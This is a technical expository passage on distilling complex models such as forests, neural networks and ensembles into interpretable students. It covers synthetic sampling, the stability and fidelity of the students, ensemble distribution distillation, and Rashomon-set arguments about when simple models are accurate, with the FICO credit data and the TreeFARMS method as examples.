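The simplest way to make a synthetic record is to draw each variable separately, as TREPAN did, but this ignores correlations between variables. Zhou, Xu and Hooker mostly used a kernel smoother instead. It starts from a real record, adds random noise to each number and flips each yes-or-no variable with a probability of 0.1. They treated the four age groups as a single variable so that no synthetic patient could be both under 45 and over 60.

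The smoother keeps synthetic cases near real ones, but it weakens correlations. Suppose two yes-or-no variables are each "yes" for half of the patients. Flipping each with probability 0.1 multiplies their correlation by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so a correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.58.

*Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation* (2020) generates synthetic records with Gibbs sampling, which redraws one variable at a time from its estimated distribution given the others. The modeller can control how far the records drift from the real ones by changing the number of rounds. The paper notes that such control is difficult with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces records while a second learns to tell them from real ones. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), a survey, warns that records very close to the real data may leak sensitive information,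 which matters if a lender gives its distillation data to an outside auditor.

Unrealistic inputs can add branches that match no real data. In *Distillation Decision Tree*, Lu and Lee (2022) distilled two models of house prices around Boston into decision trees. Two branches of the tree distilled from a support vector machine contained none of the 506 real observations. The tree distilled from a random forest predicted a price of about $25,500 for a house with seven or more rooms in a poorer area, less than for a smaller house in a richer area. That branch held 1.2% of the observations, or about six, and Lu and Lee advise checking this percentage before relying on a branch.

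Unlikely inputs can also be useful. In the earlier example of age and credit history, the surrogate and the teacher would give different predictions for a synthetic applicant aged 40 with a short history. Zhou, Xu and Hooker found that drawing each variable separately made trees of depth three more stable, but made deeper trees slightly less stable or had little effect on them. They caution that the candidates may then differ mainly on combinations that rarely occur. A modeller who trains on such inputs should therefore measure fidelity on real cases.

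### Drawing new inputs at each node

TREPAN generates extra inputs for each node, while Breiman and Shang's born-again method draws them from the whole population and discards those that do not reach the node. If 1% of inputs reach a node, a sample of 2,000 leaves about 20 for choosing the split.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, avoid the waste with active sampling. They describe the real data by a mixture of bell curves, from which they can draw directly within the limits that the earlier tests set. Every node then gets its full 2,000 inputs. They extracted ten trees from one forest that predicted diabetes risk, and counted how often corresponding nodes in two trees had the same variable and threshold:

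| Inputs | Active sampling | Born-again method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 52% | 22% |
| 20,000 | 67% | 25% |

Their trees also had higher fidelity than CART's on all 12 additional benchmark problems, though sometimes only slightly. But even with 20,000 inputs per node, a third of the nodes differed between runs.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker let the number of inputs vary. At each node, their algorithm keeps drawing until another draw would probably lead to the same split, up to a limit of 500,000. On eight data sets, they compared it with a method that draws one fixed sample, nine times the size of the training data. On five of the data sets, 100 runs of the fixed method gave 100 different trees. Their method gave between 4 and 41, depending on the data set. Fidelity was about the same for both, so a modeller who looks only at fidelity probably would not notice the instability.

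One of these data sets contained 836 people's answers to an 88-question test for depression. The most common tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. It uses at most five questions and gives the same answer as the forest 90% of the time. Some of its splits could still require 500,000 synthetic people.

### Sampling until one student clearly wins

Testing split by split works only for trees. The later method of Zhou, Xu and Hooker compares whole students, so it works for any class of readable model:

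1. Generate many candidate students, for example by training 100 trees on separate synthetic samples. Limit their size.
2. Draw a new sample of n inputs, starting with 1,000, and query the teacher on them.
3. Group candidates with the same structure. Two trees share a structure if they test the same variables at the same nodes, even with different thresholds. Keep the candidate in each group that best matches the teacher.
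4. Find the best match overall. For each rival, estimate the probability that another sample of the same size would put the rival ahead.
5. Add up these probabilities. If the total is below 5%, stop. Otherwise, increase n and start again, up to a maximum of 100,000.

Step 4 relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. Suppose tree A matches the forest on 91% of inputs and tree B on 90%, with only A matching on 5% and only B on 4%. Each input scores +1 if only A matches, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.01, which is the difference in fidelity, and the standard deviation of the scores is 0.3.

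With 1,000 inputs, the average has a standard error of 0.3/√1,000, or 0.0095. This is nearly as large as the difference itself, so about one draw in seven would put B ahead. A 95% confidence interval around a measured difference of 0.01 just excludes zero when:

```
1.96 × 0.3 / √n = 0.01      so   n = (1.96 × 0.3 / 0.01)² ≈ 3,460
```

Zhou, Xu and Hooker's rule is stricter because it concerns what a second draw would show. The first draw and the second both vary, which doubles the variance:

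```
n > 2 · z² · σ² / gap²  =  2 × 1.645² × 0.3² / 0.01²  ≈  4,870
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and z is 1.645 for a 5% risk. With only 3,460 inputs, the estimated risk that a second draw reverses the order is about 8%.

The method needs more inputs when there are more rivals. The probability that at least one of them overtakes A is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, a bound known as the Bonferroni correction. With 20 rivals as close as B, each can be allowed only a 0.25% chance of overtaking A, which takes about 14,200 inputs. The size of the gap matters even more. If B were only 0.001 behind with the same standard deviation, the method would need about 487,000 inputs, so it would reach its limit first and return whichever tree was ahead.

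### Experiments on two medical data sets

Besides tree students, Zhou, Xu and Hooker tested falling rule lists, which are ordered if-then rules with the highest-risk patients first, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. The second data set contained measurements of cell nuclei from 569 breast masses. For each data set, they trained one forest and distilled it 100 times. The table shows the share of runs that produced the most common structure, first with 1,000 inputs and then with the full method.

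| Student | Mammograms (961 cases) | Cell nuclei (569 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth three | 44% → 100% | 11% → 94% |
| Falling rule list, up to three rules | 21% → 94% | 33% → 100% |
| Formula | 66% → 83% | 48% → 95% |

The most common structure sometimes changed as the sample grew. For the mammogram rule lists, the structure that was most common in the end appeared in only 19% of the small-sample runs, while the one that was most common at first fell to 1%.

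Counting structures can also exaggerate how much the students differ. The most common and third most common mammogram trees test for irregular shape and circumscribed margin in opposite orders. Both trees test every patient for both features, and each of the four resulting groups then gets the same third test in both trees. All the variables are yes-or-no, so the two trees sort patients identically. Together they account for 62 of the 100 runs. Another such pair accounts for 29 and differs from the first only in which age range it tests for in one of the four groups. At least 91 of the 100 trees are therefore versions of two very similar models.

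Two equivalent trees have the same fidelity no matter how many inputs are used to compare them, yet the full method chose the same order of tests every time. This is probably because CART, given a large sample, nearly always puts the same variable first, so the other order disappears from the candidates. If so, the agreement on irregular shape as the first test reflects how CART grows trees as much as it reflects the forest.

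The older approximation trees did worse in the same experiments. For the cell data, their most common structure appeared in only 14% of runs. But in the 2018 tests, the most common structure appeared in 69% of runs, even though those trees were deeper and their thresholds had to match as well. The 2018 tests allowed five times as many inputs and added noise differently, so the 14% may be due more to the settings than to the method.

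Larger students are much harder to stabilise. A tree of depth three has at most seven tests, while one of depth seven has up to 127, and many combinations of those tests give almost the same predictions. At depth seven on the cell data, the method brought no visible improvement. The published results also omit the fidelity of the chosen students, so readers can't tell whether the predictions of the stable depth-three trees closely matched the forest's.

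Lu and Lee stabilise only the top of the tree, where people look for explanations, and grow large ordinary subtrees below it to keep fidelity high. They repeat the search for each upper split about 100 times and keep the most frequent result. In a simulation, eight of the nine upper splits used the same variable in every repetition, and the ninth did so in 97% of them. This was an easy test because there were only two variables to choose from.

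### Retrained teachers and wrong reasons

In each of Zhou, Xu and Hooker's experiments, all 100 runs used the same forest. A forest trained on 961 other patients might produce a different stable student, and extra synthetic inputs would not reveal this, because they only help describe the existing forest more precisely. The researchers acknowledge that this uncertainty can't be reduced without more training data. They mention retraining the teacher on resampled records as a brute-force way to measure it, but warn that this may take too much computation and give inconsistent estimates.

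For forests, statisticians can estimate how much each prediction would vary with a new training set. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker use this estimate to test whether the forest's predictions within a node differ by more than such variation would explain. If they don't, a further split would probably copy noise. The test helps to decide where a tree should stop splitting, but not whether its first split would stay the same after retraining.

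Lu and Lee's house-price models show how much the choice of teacher can matter. The three most important variables in the forest's student were residents' social status, the number of rooms and air pollution. In the support vector machine's student, crime replaced pollution. Lu and Lee consider both explanations valid, and suggest that a property consultant choose the one that matches a client's concerns. That is poor advice if the client wants to know how the consultant arrived at a price, because only the student of the model that produced the price can be used to explain it.

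A student can also be perfectly stable and give the wrong reasons. If the forest in the earlier income-and-savings example relied slightly more on income, then with enough inputs the method would choose the income-only student every time, even though the forest also uses savings. Stability doesn't guarantee fidelity either. *φ-Table* (2025) measured both for linear surrogates on several data sets. The surrogate for bicycle rentals had the lowest fidelity but fairly stable coefficients, while the one for California house prices had moderate fidelity and the least stable coefficients.

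If the same reason appears in repeated distillations, an auditor can check it against the teacher. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker distilled a forest trained on the COMPAS records into a tree that could be examined for explicit racial bias, and one of the tree's 15 nodes tests race. If that test recurred in repeated runs, the auditor could rule out chance in the sampling as the cause. She could find out whether the forest itself uses race by changing only the recorded race in a set of cases and seeing whether the forest's predictions change.

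## Neural network ensembles whose students do not match them

A ten-leaf tree may disagree with a forest because it is too small, but students large enough to match their teachers can disagree with them too. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled neural networks into students with the same architecture. Such a student could match its teacher perfectly by having the same weights, the adjustable numbers that determine a network's predictions. In most of the experiments, the student still disagreed with the teacher on 10% to 25% of test cases.

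None of these students is interpretable. The main one, ResNet-56, has 56 layers, and nobody can follow a prediction through them. But the experiments distinguished fidelity from generalisation (accuracy on new cases), two things that earlier work on distillation had often conflated. They also tested several explanations for low fidelity, some of which could apply to interpretable students too.

### Temperature and the training loss

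Stanton and colleagues used a loss from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). This loss softens the teacher's probabilities with a temperature so that the student can learn from the ratios between the smallest ones, which carry information about how the teacher generalises. For example, a network is much more likely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck than for a carrot.

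A network computes a logit z for each class k and converts the logits into probabilities:

```
p(k; τ) = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)
```

The temperature τ is normally 1. If the logits are 10 for car, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At τ = 4 they become 77%, 17% and 6%. The full loss for one case is:

```
α · [ −Σ_k y_k · ln p_S(k; 1) ]  +  (1 − α) · [ −τ² · Σ_k p_T(k; τ) · ln p_S(k; τ) ]
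```

The left-hand term is the usual loss on the observed outcome, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The right-hand term is lowest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's, and α sets the balance between the two. Raising the temperature τ weakens the teacher's influence on training by a factor of about τ², partly because the formula divides the logits by τ and partly because softened probabilities lie closer together. Multiplying the right-hand term by τ² offsets this.

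Stanton and colleagues set α to 0 in their main experiments, so the students learned only from the teacher. When the teacher was an ensemble, they averaged the members' probabilities and then applied the temperature.

At very high temperatures, matching the teacher's softened probabilities is equivalent to minimizing squared error on the logits, the method Ba and Caruana preferred, provided that the logits for each case average zero. Hinton and colleagues found that very small students did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, probably because they lacked the capacity to also learn about the least likely classes. Credit and criminal justice problems usually have only two classes, so there are no ratios between wrong classes to learn, and the teacher's probabilities show only how confident it is.

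Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's outputs at τ = 20, it made 74. In another test, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they raised the one number that sets how readily the student predicts 3, it misread only 14 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to 3 for images of other digits.

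Hinton and colleagues also distilled ten speech-recognition networks into one. The ensemble classified 61.1% of short sound segments correctly, the student 60.8%, and a single network trained on labels 58.9%. All these results measure accuracy, and the researchers did not report how often student and teacher agreed.

### One easy case and several hard ones

Stanton and colleagues first distilled LeNet-5, a small network for reading digits. They trained the teacher on only 200 images, which limited its accuracy to 84–86%. They then distilled it using all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 697,932 other images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test cases. The student's accuracy did not improve, as one would expect of a near-perfect copy.

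The harder task was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The teacher and student were both ResNet-56 networks, and their agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images. The student was more accurate than its teacher when there were few synthetic images, but its accuracy fell towards the teacher's as agreement rose.

When the teacher was an ensemble of three ResNet-56 networks, the student's fidelity and accuracy rose together, but it still fell well short of the ensemble. With five networks, the student agreed with the ensemble 84.5% of the time using ordinary flipped and cropped images, and 86% using the best other method of varying the images.

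Stanton and colleagues report their CIFAR-100 accuracies only in graphs, but they give exact figures for two other tasks, classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative and sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. In both, the student had the same architecture as one member of the teacher.

| Task | Networks in teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
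| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

### Why disagreeing with the teacher can help

A perfect copy has the same accuracy as its teacher, so a student can do better only by disagreeing. IMDB has two classes, so exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, and the table is enough to calculate how often each is. The student of a single network was right where its teacher was wrong on 7.3% of reviews, and wrong where its teacher was right on 6.3%. For the student of five networks, the figures were 4.1% and 5.1%.

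A likely reason is that some of a single network's mistakes come from chance in training, such as its random starting weights. A student that starts from different weights may not repeat these mistakes. An ensemble averages out many of them, which leaves fewer for the student to correct. The ensemble is also more accurate than the student would be if trained on labels, so copying it more closely usually helps. On CIFAR-100, the student's accuracy barely improved once the ensemble had more than four members, although the ensemble's accuracy and its agreement with the student kept rising up to 12 members.

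Agreement can also be high without any copying. Stanton and colleagues trained some students on the predictions of a different ensemble, and these students often agreed with the original ensemble nearly as much as its own students did. Much of an 85% agreement may therefore arise only because both models are fairly accurate, as with the reference tree in the digit simulation. Training a second student on a different teacher is a useful check for readable models too.

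### Testing capacity, data and optimisation

When a student has the same architecture as its single teacher, lack of capacity cannot explain its low fidelity. For ensembles, Stanton and colleagues tried students with about twice as many layers, which raised agreement by only two or three percentage points. Another type of network, VGG-16, also did not exceed 85% agreement.

The researchers then tested whether the student matched the teacher poorly because it was distilled on the wrong images. The teacher had already trained on those images and might have been unusually confident about them. They split the CIFAR-100 training set in half, trained the teacher on one half, and distilled it on that half, the other half, or both. Students distilled on the half the teacher hadn't seen matched it better than those distilled on the teacher's own half, but were less accurate. The best agreement was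 still only about 85%. Adding random noise or photographs of house numbers lowered both fidelity and accuracy.

The most informative test measured agreement on the distillation data itself. With 50,000 synthetic images, a student of a single network matched its teacher on only 95% of the images used to train the student. With heavily altered images, agreement fell to 60%. Extra data can therefore improve agreement on new cases while making the student harder to train.

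To study that problem, the researchers distilled a smaller network, ResNet-20, into a student with the same architecture. The student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the training data, and on 83% after 5,000. A different optimisation method did worse.

They then started the student part of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights. The student reached almost 100% agreement with the teacher when it started three eighths of the way there, but not when it started a quarter of the way. So a near-perfect solution existed, but training from random weights settled on a worse one. Starting from the teacher's initial weights did not help.

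This failure does not apply to CART, which has no weights to adjust, but the same diagnosis is useful for a tree. If a tree disagrees with its teacher even on the distillation data, more cases drawn the same way are unlikely to help. If it agrees on that data but not on new cases, more or better distillation data may help.

### The soft decision tree

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, wanted a student whose decisions people could follow. Each internal node of their tree has a filter, which is a weight for every input variable. For an image, this means one weight per pixel. The node multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of going right:

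```
P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp( −β · (w·x + b) ))
```

Here x is the input, w is the filter, b is a constant, and β controls how sharp the decisions are, with larger values making them sharper. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the classes. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the tree's prediction comes from the most probable leaf. Because every decision is a probability, gradient descent can train the whole tree at once, as it does a neural network.

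The table shows accuracy on three tasks: MNIST, Connect4 and Letter. Connect4 involves predicting who will win a board game from a given position, and Letter involves identifying a capital letter from a set of measurements. The trees have a depth of eight for MNIST and Connect4. For Letter, the tree trained on labels has a depth of nine, and the teacher is an ensemble of networks.

| Task | Teacher | Tree trained on labels | Tree trained with the teacher |
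|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% |
| Connect4 | not given | 78.63% | 80.60% |
| Letter | 95.9% | 78.0% | 81.0% |

Distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap between tree and teacher on MNIST, but only a sixth on Letter. Frosst and Hinton did not report fidelity, but the accuracies set limits on it. The tree must agree with the network on between 96.0% and 97.6% of MNIST test images, and with the ensemble on between 76.9% and 85.1% of Letter cases. The MNIST targets combined the true labels with the teacher's predictions, so the gain there did not come from the teacher's outputs alone.

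The filters can be informative when people can view them as pictures. In a smaller MNIST tree, one node separates 3 from 8 by detecting the strokes that would close the open side of a 3. The first node of the Connect4 tree distinguishes games with pieces near the edges from games with pieces in the centre.

But reading a whole path takes far more work than reading one in an ordinary tree. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the eight filters along a path contain 6,272 weights. With a table of loan applications, the filters could not be viewed as images, and each node would use a weighted sum of age, income, debt and every other variable.

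A reader who follows the likelier branch at each node can also end up at the wrong leaf. Suppose the first node sends a case right with probability 0.55 and left with probability 0.45. If the next node on the right splits evenly, each leaf there has a probability of 0.275. If the next node on the left sends the case to one leaf with probability 0.9, that leaf has a probability of 0.405 and determines the prediction. A larger β makes this error less common.

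Looking inside a network may be another way to distil it into an ordinary decision tree. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes an algorithm that does this in polynomial time, but it requires access to the network's internal structure as well as its predictions. An auditor who has only the predictions would still need a method like TREPAN.

### Later studies of fidelity and accuracy

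Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, gave students fewer training examples than their teachers had. On CIFAR-100, a student with a tenth of the teacher's images reached 35.4% accuracy when trained on labels and 60.8% when trained on the teacher's predictions. When the student had all the images, distillation added only 2.1 percentage points.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that the students that gained most in accuracy tended to gain most in fidelity, although none reached 100% fidelity. They present this as a revision of Stanton and colleagues' conclusions, but the two results seem compatible. Like a single network compared with an ensemble, a student with little data is much less accurate than its teacher, so copying the teacher brings large gains. The correlation doesn't prove that copying causes those gains, since a student that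 becomes more accurate for any reason will agree more often with an accurate teacher.

A hospital that trains both teacher and student on the same records should not expect gains of this size. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, prove that in some cases it would gain no accuracy at all. Their result covers generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, and students that use only some of the teacher's variables. Fitting a logistic regression without a penalty means solving these equations:

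```
teacher:  Σ_i x_ij · (y_i − p_i) = 0     for each variable j in the teacher
student:  Σ_i x_ij · (t_i − q_i) = 0     for each variable j in the student
```

The teacher's equations make the sum of x·y over patients equal the sum of x·p for every variable x, where y is a patient's outcome and p is the teacher's probability. Training the student on the teacher's probabilities instead of the outcomes therefore leaves its equations unchanged and gives the same coefficients. Distillation only reaches them faster, especially when outcomes are noisy, and speed hardly matters for a regression with five variables. A forest's predictions need not satisfy these equations, so a student of a forest can end up with different coefficients.

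*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested language model students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. Distillation improved average performance by up to 10% for the smaller students but only about 1.3% for the largest. On mathematical problems, students that agreed more with their teachers did not generally do better. On one arithmetic test, the rank correlation between agreement and the students' results was −0.63.

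Ramesh and colleagues also compared students' written reasoning with their teachers' and found that the similarity between them had little relation to the students' results. They measured similarity by shared wording and, as a check, by a numerical comparison of meaning. Neither measure shows whether two models reached an answer in the same way, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The evidence is therefore stronger for differences in answers than for differences in reasoning.

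Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that a student's score on its main task is weak evidence of whether it has kept its teacher's other properties. A student can be as accurate as its teacher but less reliable for some groups of people, or less well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match observed frequencies less closely. Wang calls distillation a "lossy projection" because training constrains only the outputs the modeller compares. Wang proposes that developers publish a statement of which properties matter for the intended use, which of them the student lost, and why those losses are acceptable.

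Wang argues from other people's studies and reports no new experiment, but Stanton and colleagues' results illustrate the point about calibration. Among students of an ensemble, the one with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, even when another was more accurate. A lender who sets interest rates from predicted probabilities might therefore prefer the student with higher fidelity.

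### Losing the disagreement among members

Averaging an ensemble's predictions loses information before the student is trained. Suppose ten models all give loan applicant A a 0.5 probability of default, but five of them give applicant B a probability of 0 and the other five give 1. The average is 0.5 for both applicants, so the student receives the same target.

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) separates the two cases using entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50:50 prediction and 0 for a certain one.

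```
disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

applicant A:   1 − 1 = 0 bits
applicant B:   1 − 0 = 1 bit
```

The members agree that A's outcome can't be predicted from the recorded facts. Malinin and colleagues call this kind of unpredictability data uncertainty. The members' disagreement about B suggests knowledge uncertainty, which arises when the training data contain few similar cases. The lender might reasonably send B's application to a loan officer or ask for more documents. Reconciling the models first would also remove this signal.

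Ensemble distribution distillation trains the student to reproduce the spread of the members' predictions as well as their average. With two classes, the student outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which define a distribution over possible probabilities of default:

```
average = a / (a + b)
spread  = √[ average · (1 − average) / (a + b + 1) ]
```

If a and b are both 50, the average is 0.5 and the spread (standard deviation) is 0.05, close to applicant A's values. If both are 0.1, the average is still 0.5 but the spread is 0.46, close to applicant B's. Training chooses a and b to make the members' individual predictions as likely as possible. For more than two classes, the method uses the Dirichlet distribution, which has one such number for each class.

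Malinin and colleagues tested this with ensembles of 100 networks on three sets of photographs. The table gives error rates:

| Data set | Single network | Ensemble | Student of the average | Student of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0% | 6.2% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4% | 26.3% | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 41.8% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 37.6% |

Learning the distribution reduced accuracy somewhat on CIFAR-10 but not on the other two datasets. It helped more with recognising unfamiliar inputs. The researchers mixed CIFAR-100 photographs with pictures from another collection, LSUN, and measured how often a model was more uncertain about a random LSUN picture than about a random CIFAR-100 one. Disagreement within the ensemble ranked the two pictures correctly 88.4% of the time. The student of the distribution was correct 83.8% of the time, and the student of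 the average, which provides only a measure of overall uncertainty, 73.8%.

In a test on artificial data, the student was wrongly confident in some places far from the training cases until the researchers added extra inputs there. The Dirichlet distribution also cannot represent every pattern of disagreement among ensemble members, such as half predicting 0.2 and the other half 0.7. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) extends the method to tasks with many more classes.

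All these students are neural networks, so the experiments do not show how much complexity the method would add to a readable model. A tree could store a and b in each leaf, but it would need more leaves. An ordinary tree can put applicants A and B in the same leaf because they have the same average, but a tree that also represents disagreement has to separate them. A points score would need a second set of points.

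Small trees have a further problem, because each leaf covers many people. Suppose a leaf contains some applicants to whom every member of the ensemble gives a risk of 0.1 and others to whom every member gives 0.9. A single distribution fitted to all these predictions would have a wide spread, even though the members agree about every applicant. The lender can avoid this by first computing the disagreement about each applicant, then training a separate small tree to predict it. A loan officer would then have two trees to read, one for the risk of default and one for how much the members disagree about that risk.

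## Searching for an accurate simple model directly: the FICO credit data

The students in the earlier sections all copied a teacher's predictions or reused its parts. A lender with repayment records can instead fit a small model directly to those records. Fidelity to a teacher is then not a concern, but this approach works only if an accurate small model exists and the lender can find it.

### The 2018 FICO challenge

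The Explainable Machine Learning Challenge of 2018 asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default from FICO's data and then explain it. A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin (2018) reports in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on these data. A team that included Rudin won the FICO Recognition Prize with an additive model that needed no separate explanation.

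Rudin does not give the accuracies behind this claim, so readers can't tell how large a gap she would still count as no difference. Suppose a lender tests two models on 2,000 applicants, and the models disagree on 10% of them. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then √(0.10 / 2,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The lender could easily miss a true difference of one point, which may matter if it has a million customers.

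Rudin makes the same claim about most data with meaningful variables, such as age or number of late payments. She argues that reading a model can also make the next one more accurate. When she worked to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again gave much larger gains, and the most accurate final models were small. A competition on fixed data can't show this advantage. But a team could use a readable model to find the errors and then train a black box on the corrected data, so the gains are only partly a reason to deploy the readable model.

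### The Rashomon set argument

Rudin offers a technical reason why accurate interpretable models might exist in many fields:

1. Because data are finite, many different models can fit them about equally well.
2. On many problems this Rashomon set is large, and its members make different predictions.
3. A large, varied set probably contains some models that simpler ones can approximate well.
4. An accurate interpretable model therefore often exists, although finding it may be hard.

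Because random forests, neural networks and other algorithms perform similarly on the same data, she suspects that Rashomon sets are often large. She presents the whole argument as a theory that would explain why simple models do well.

A large Rashomon set does not always contain a simple model of the kind a modeller wants. Suppose there are nine yes-or-no variables, all 512 combinations are equally common, and the outcome occurs when at least five variables are "yes". More than 10²⁰ functions get at most ten combinations wrong, which puts them within two percentage points of perfect accuracy. Yet a tree with eight leaves that tests three of the variables is right only 71% of the time. A points score that gives one point for each "yes" and predicts the outcome at five or more points is always right. Whether this Rashomon set contains a readable model therefore depends on the form of model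 that the modeller will accept.

### What the Rashomon ratio can and cannot establish

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, make the argument more precise. They define the Rashomon ratio as the share of a model class that belongs to its Rashomon set. If 50 models in a class of a million are within the tolerance, the ratio is 0.00005.

Their first result concerns a complex class, such as boosted ensembles, and a simple class inside it, such as single trees. It assumes that at least one simple model has a true error (its error on the whole population) within γ of the best complex model's. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε:

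```
training error of best simple model  ≤  true error of best complex model  +  γ  +  √( ln(1/ε) / 2n )
```

With 10,000 cases and ε at 0.05, the last term is 1.2 percentage points, so a lender who searches only the simple class will find a model that does nearly as well on the training data as the best complex model does on the population. The theorem assumes that a good simple model exists, which nobody can check in advance because it depends on true errors.

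To connect that assumption to the Rashomon ratio, Semenova and colleagues treat the simple class as a random sample of the complex one. With 100,000 simple models, the guarantee holds with 99% probability if at least 0.0053% of the complex class is good. With 1,000 simple models, the share must be at least 0.53%. They describe the random sample as artificial. Even the measured ratios they class as large are around 10⁻³⁷ per cent, so a random sample would need about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models for the same guarantee.

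Small trees are nowhere near that numerous. A tree is either a leaf or a split on one of p variables with a smaller tree on each side, so the number of trees of depth at most d is:

```
trees(d, p) = 1 + p · trees(d − 1, p − 1)²        with trees(0, p) = 1
```

For depth four and 20 yes-or-no variables this gives 8.4 × 10¹⁸, the figure Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) cite in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*. If small trees were no better than randomly chosen complex models, practically none of them would be accurate. The argument therefore holds only if simple models are accurate far more often than complex ones. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) supports this with measurements on 19 data sets, in which the Rashomon ratio fell as trees and linear models became more complex.

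A further theorem replaces the random sample with more realistic conditions. It assumes that a small change in a model's predictions changes its loss only slightly, and that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it. Under these conditions, a larger set contains more simple models. But the closeness condition matters most, because if the best complex model has a simple neighbour with nearly the same loss, an accurate simple model exists even when the Rashomon set is small. Closeness depends on how small the simple model has to be. Trees with enough leaves can approximate any smooth function, but in the earlier example of a sum of five variables, an eight-leaf tree had an R squared of only 0.45.

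For empirical evidence, Semenova and colleagues ran five algorithms on 38 data sets, including logistic regression, single trees, random forests and boosted trees. They estimated each Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees of depth seven per fold, with a tolerance of five percentage points. Where the ratio was large, all five algorithms had training accuracies within about five points of each other, and the simple ones also generalised to test data. They therefore suggest a quick check, which is to run several standard algorithms and search for a simpler model if they perform similarly. The correlation across 38 data sets makes such a search reasonable but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed, and a five-point gap in accuracy is too large for many lenders to ignore.

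In an earlier version of their paper, Semenova and colleagues suggest how to choose the complexity of the model class to search. As they let trees grow deeper, the lowest achievable training error first fell while the Rashomon ratio stayed about the same or rose. After a certain depth, the error stopped improving much and the ratio fell. They found this pattern on all 52 data sets they tried, using trees to predict classes and polynomials to predict numerical outcomes, and the turning point was often a good choice of complexity.

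*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* connects the argument to noisy outcomes, and advises practitioners who suspect their data is noisy to expect simple models to do well. Loan defaults are noisy because a borrower may, for example, lose her job a year after applying, which no one could have predicted from the application form.

### Listing every near-optimal tree

Until 2022, nobody could list the whole Rashomon set for a class as rich as decision trees. Checking 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees at a billion per second would take more than 260 years. Xin, Zhong and colleagues introduced TreeFARMS in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022). It finds every near-optimal tree without examining most of the others.

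TreeFARMS scores a tree by its training error plus a penalty λ for each leaf. An existing algorithm first finds the tree with the lowest score. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is at most 1 + ε times that score. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the lowest-scoring tree has five leaves and misclassifies 30% of applicants. Its score is 0.35, and with ε at 0.1 the cut-off is 0.385. A ten-leaf tree qualifies if it misclassifies at most 28.5% of applicants, and a three-leaf tree qualifies if it misclassifies at most 35.5%. A "near-optimal" tree can therefore be more than five percentage points less accurate than the lowest-scoring tree, because having fewer leaves reduces its penalty.

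The search builds trees from the top and discards a partial tree once no completion of it could qualify. If a partial tree has five finished and unfinished leaves in total, and the finished ones already misclassify 34% of all applicants, its score will be at least 0.39 however the others turn out, so the search can drop it and every tree that would grow from it. The search also counts errors that no tree can avoid. If two applicants have identical records and only one defaulted, every tree misclassifies one of them.

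The other difficulty is storing the set, which contains about 10¹² trees on the COMPAS data with λ at 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%. TreeFARMS saves space by grouping subtrees with the same score. If 1,000 subtrees on the left share one score and 1,000 on the right share another, they combine into a million trees, but the program stores the pair of groups only once.

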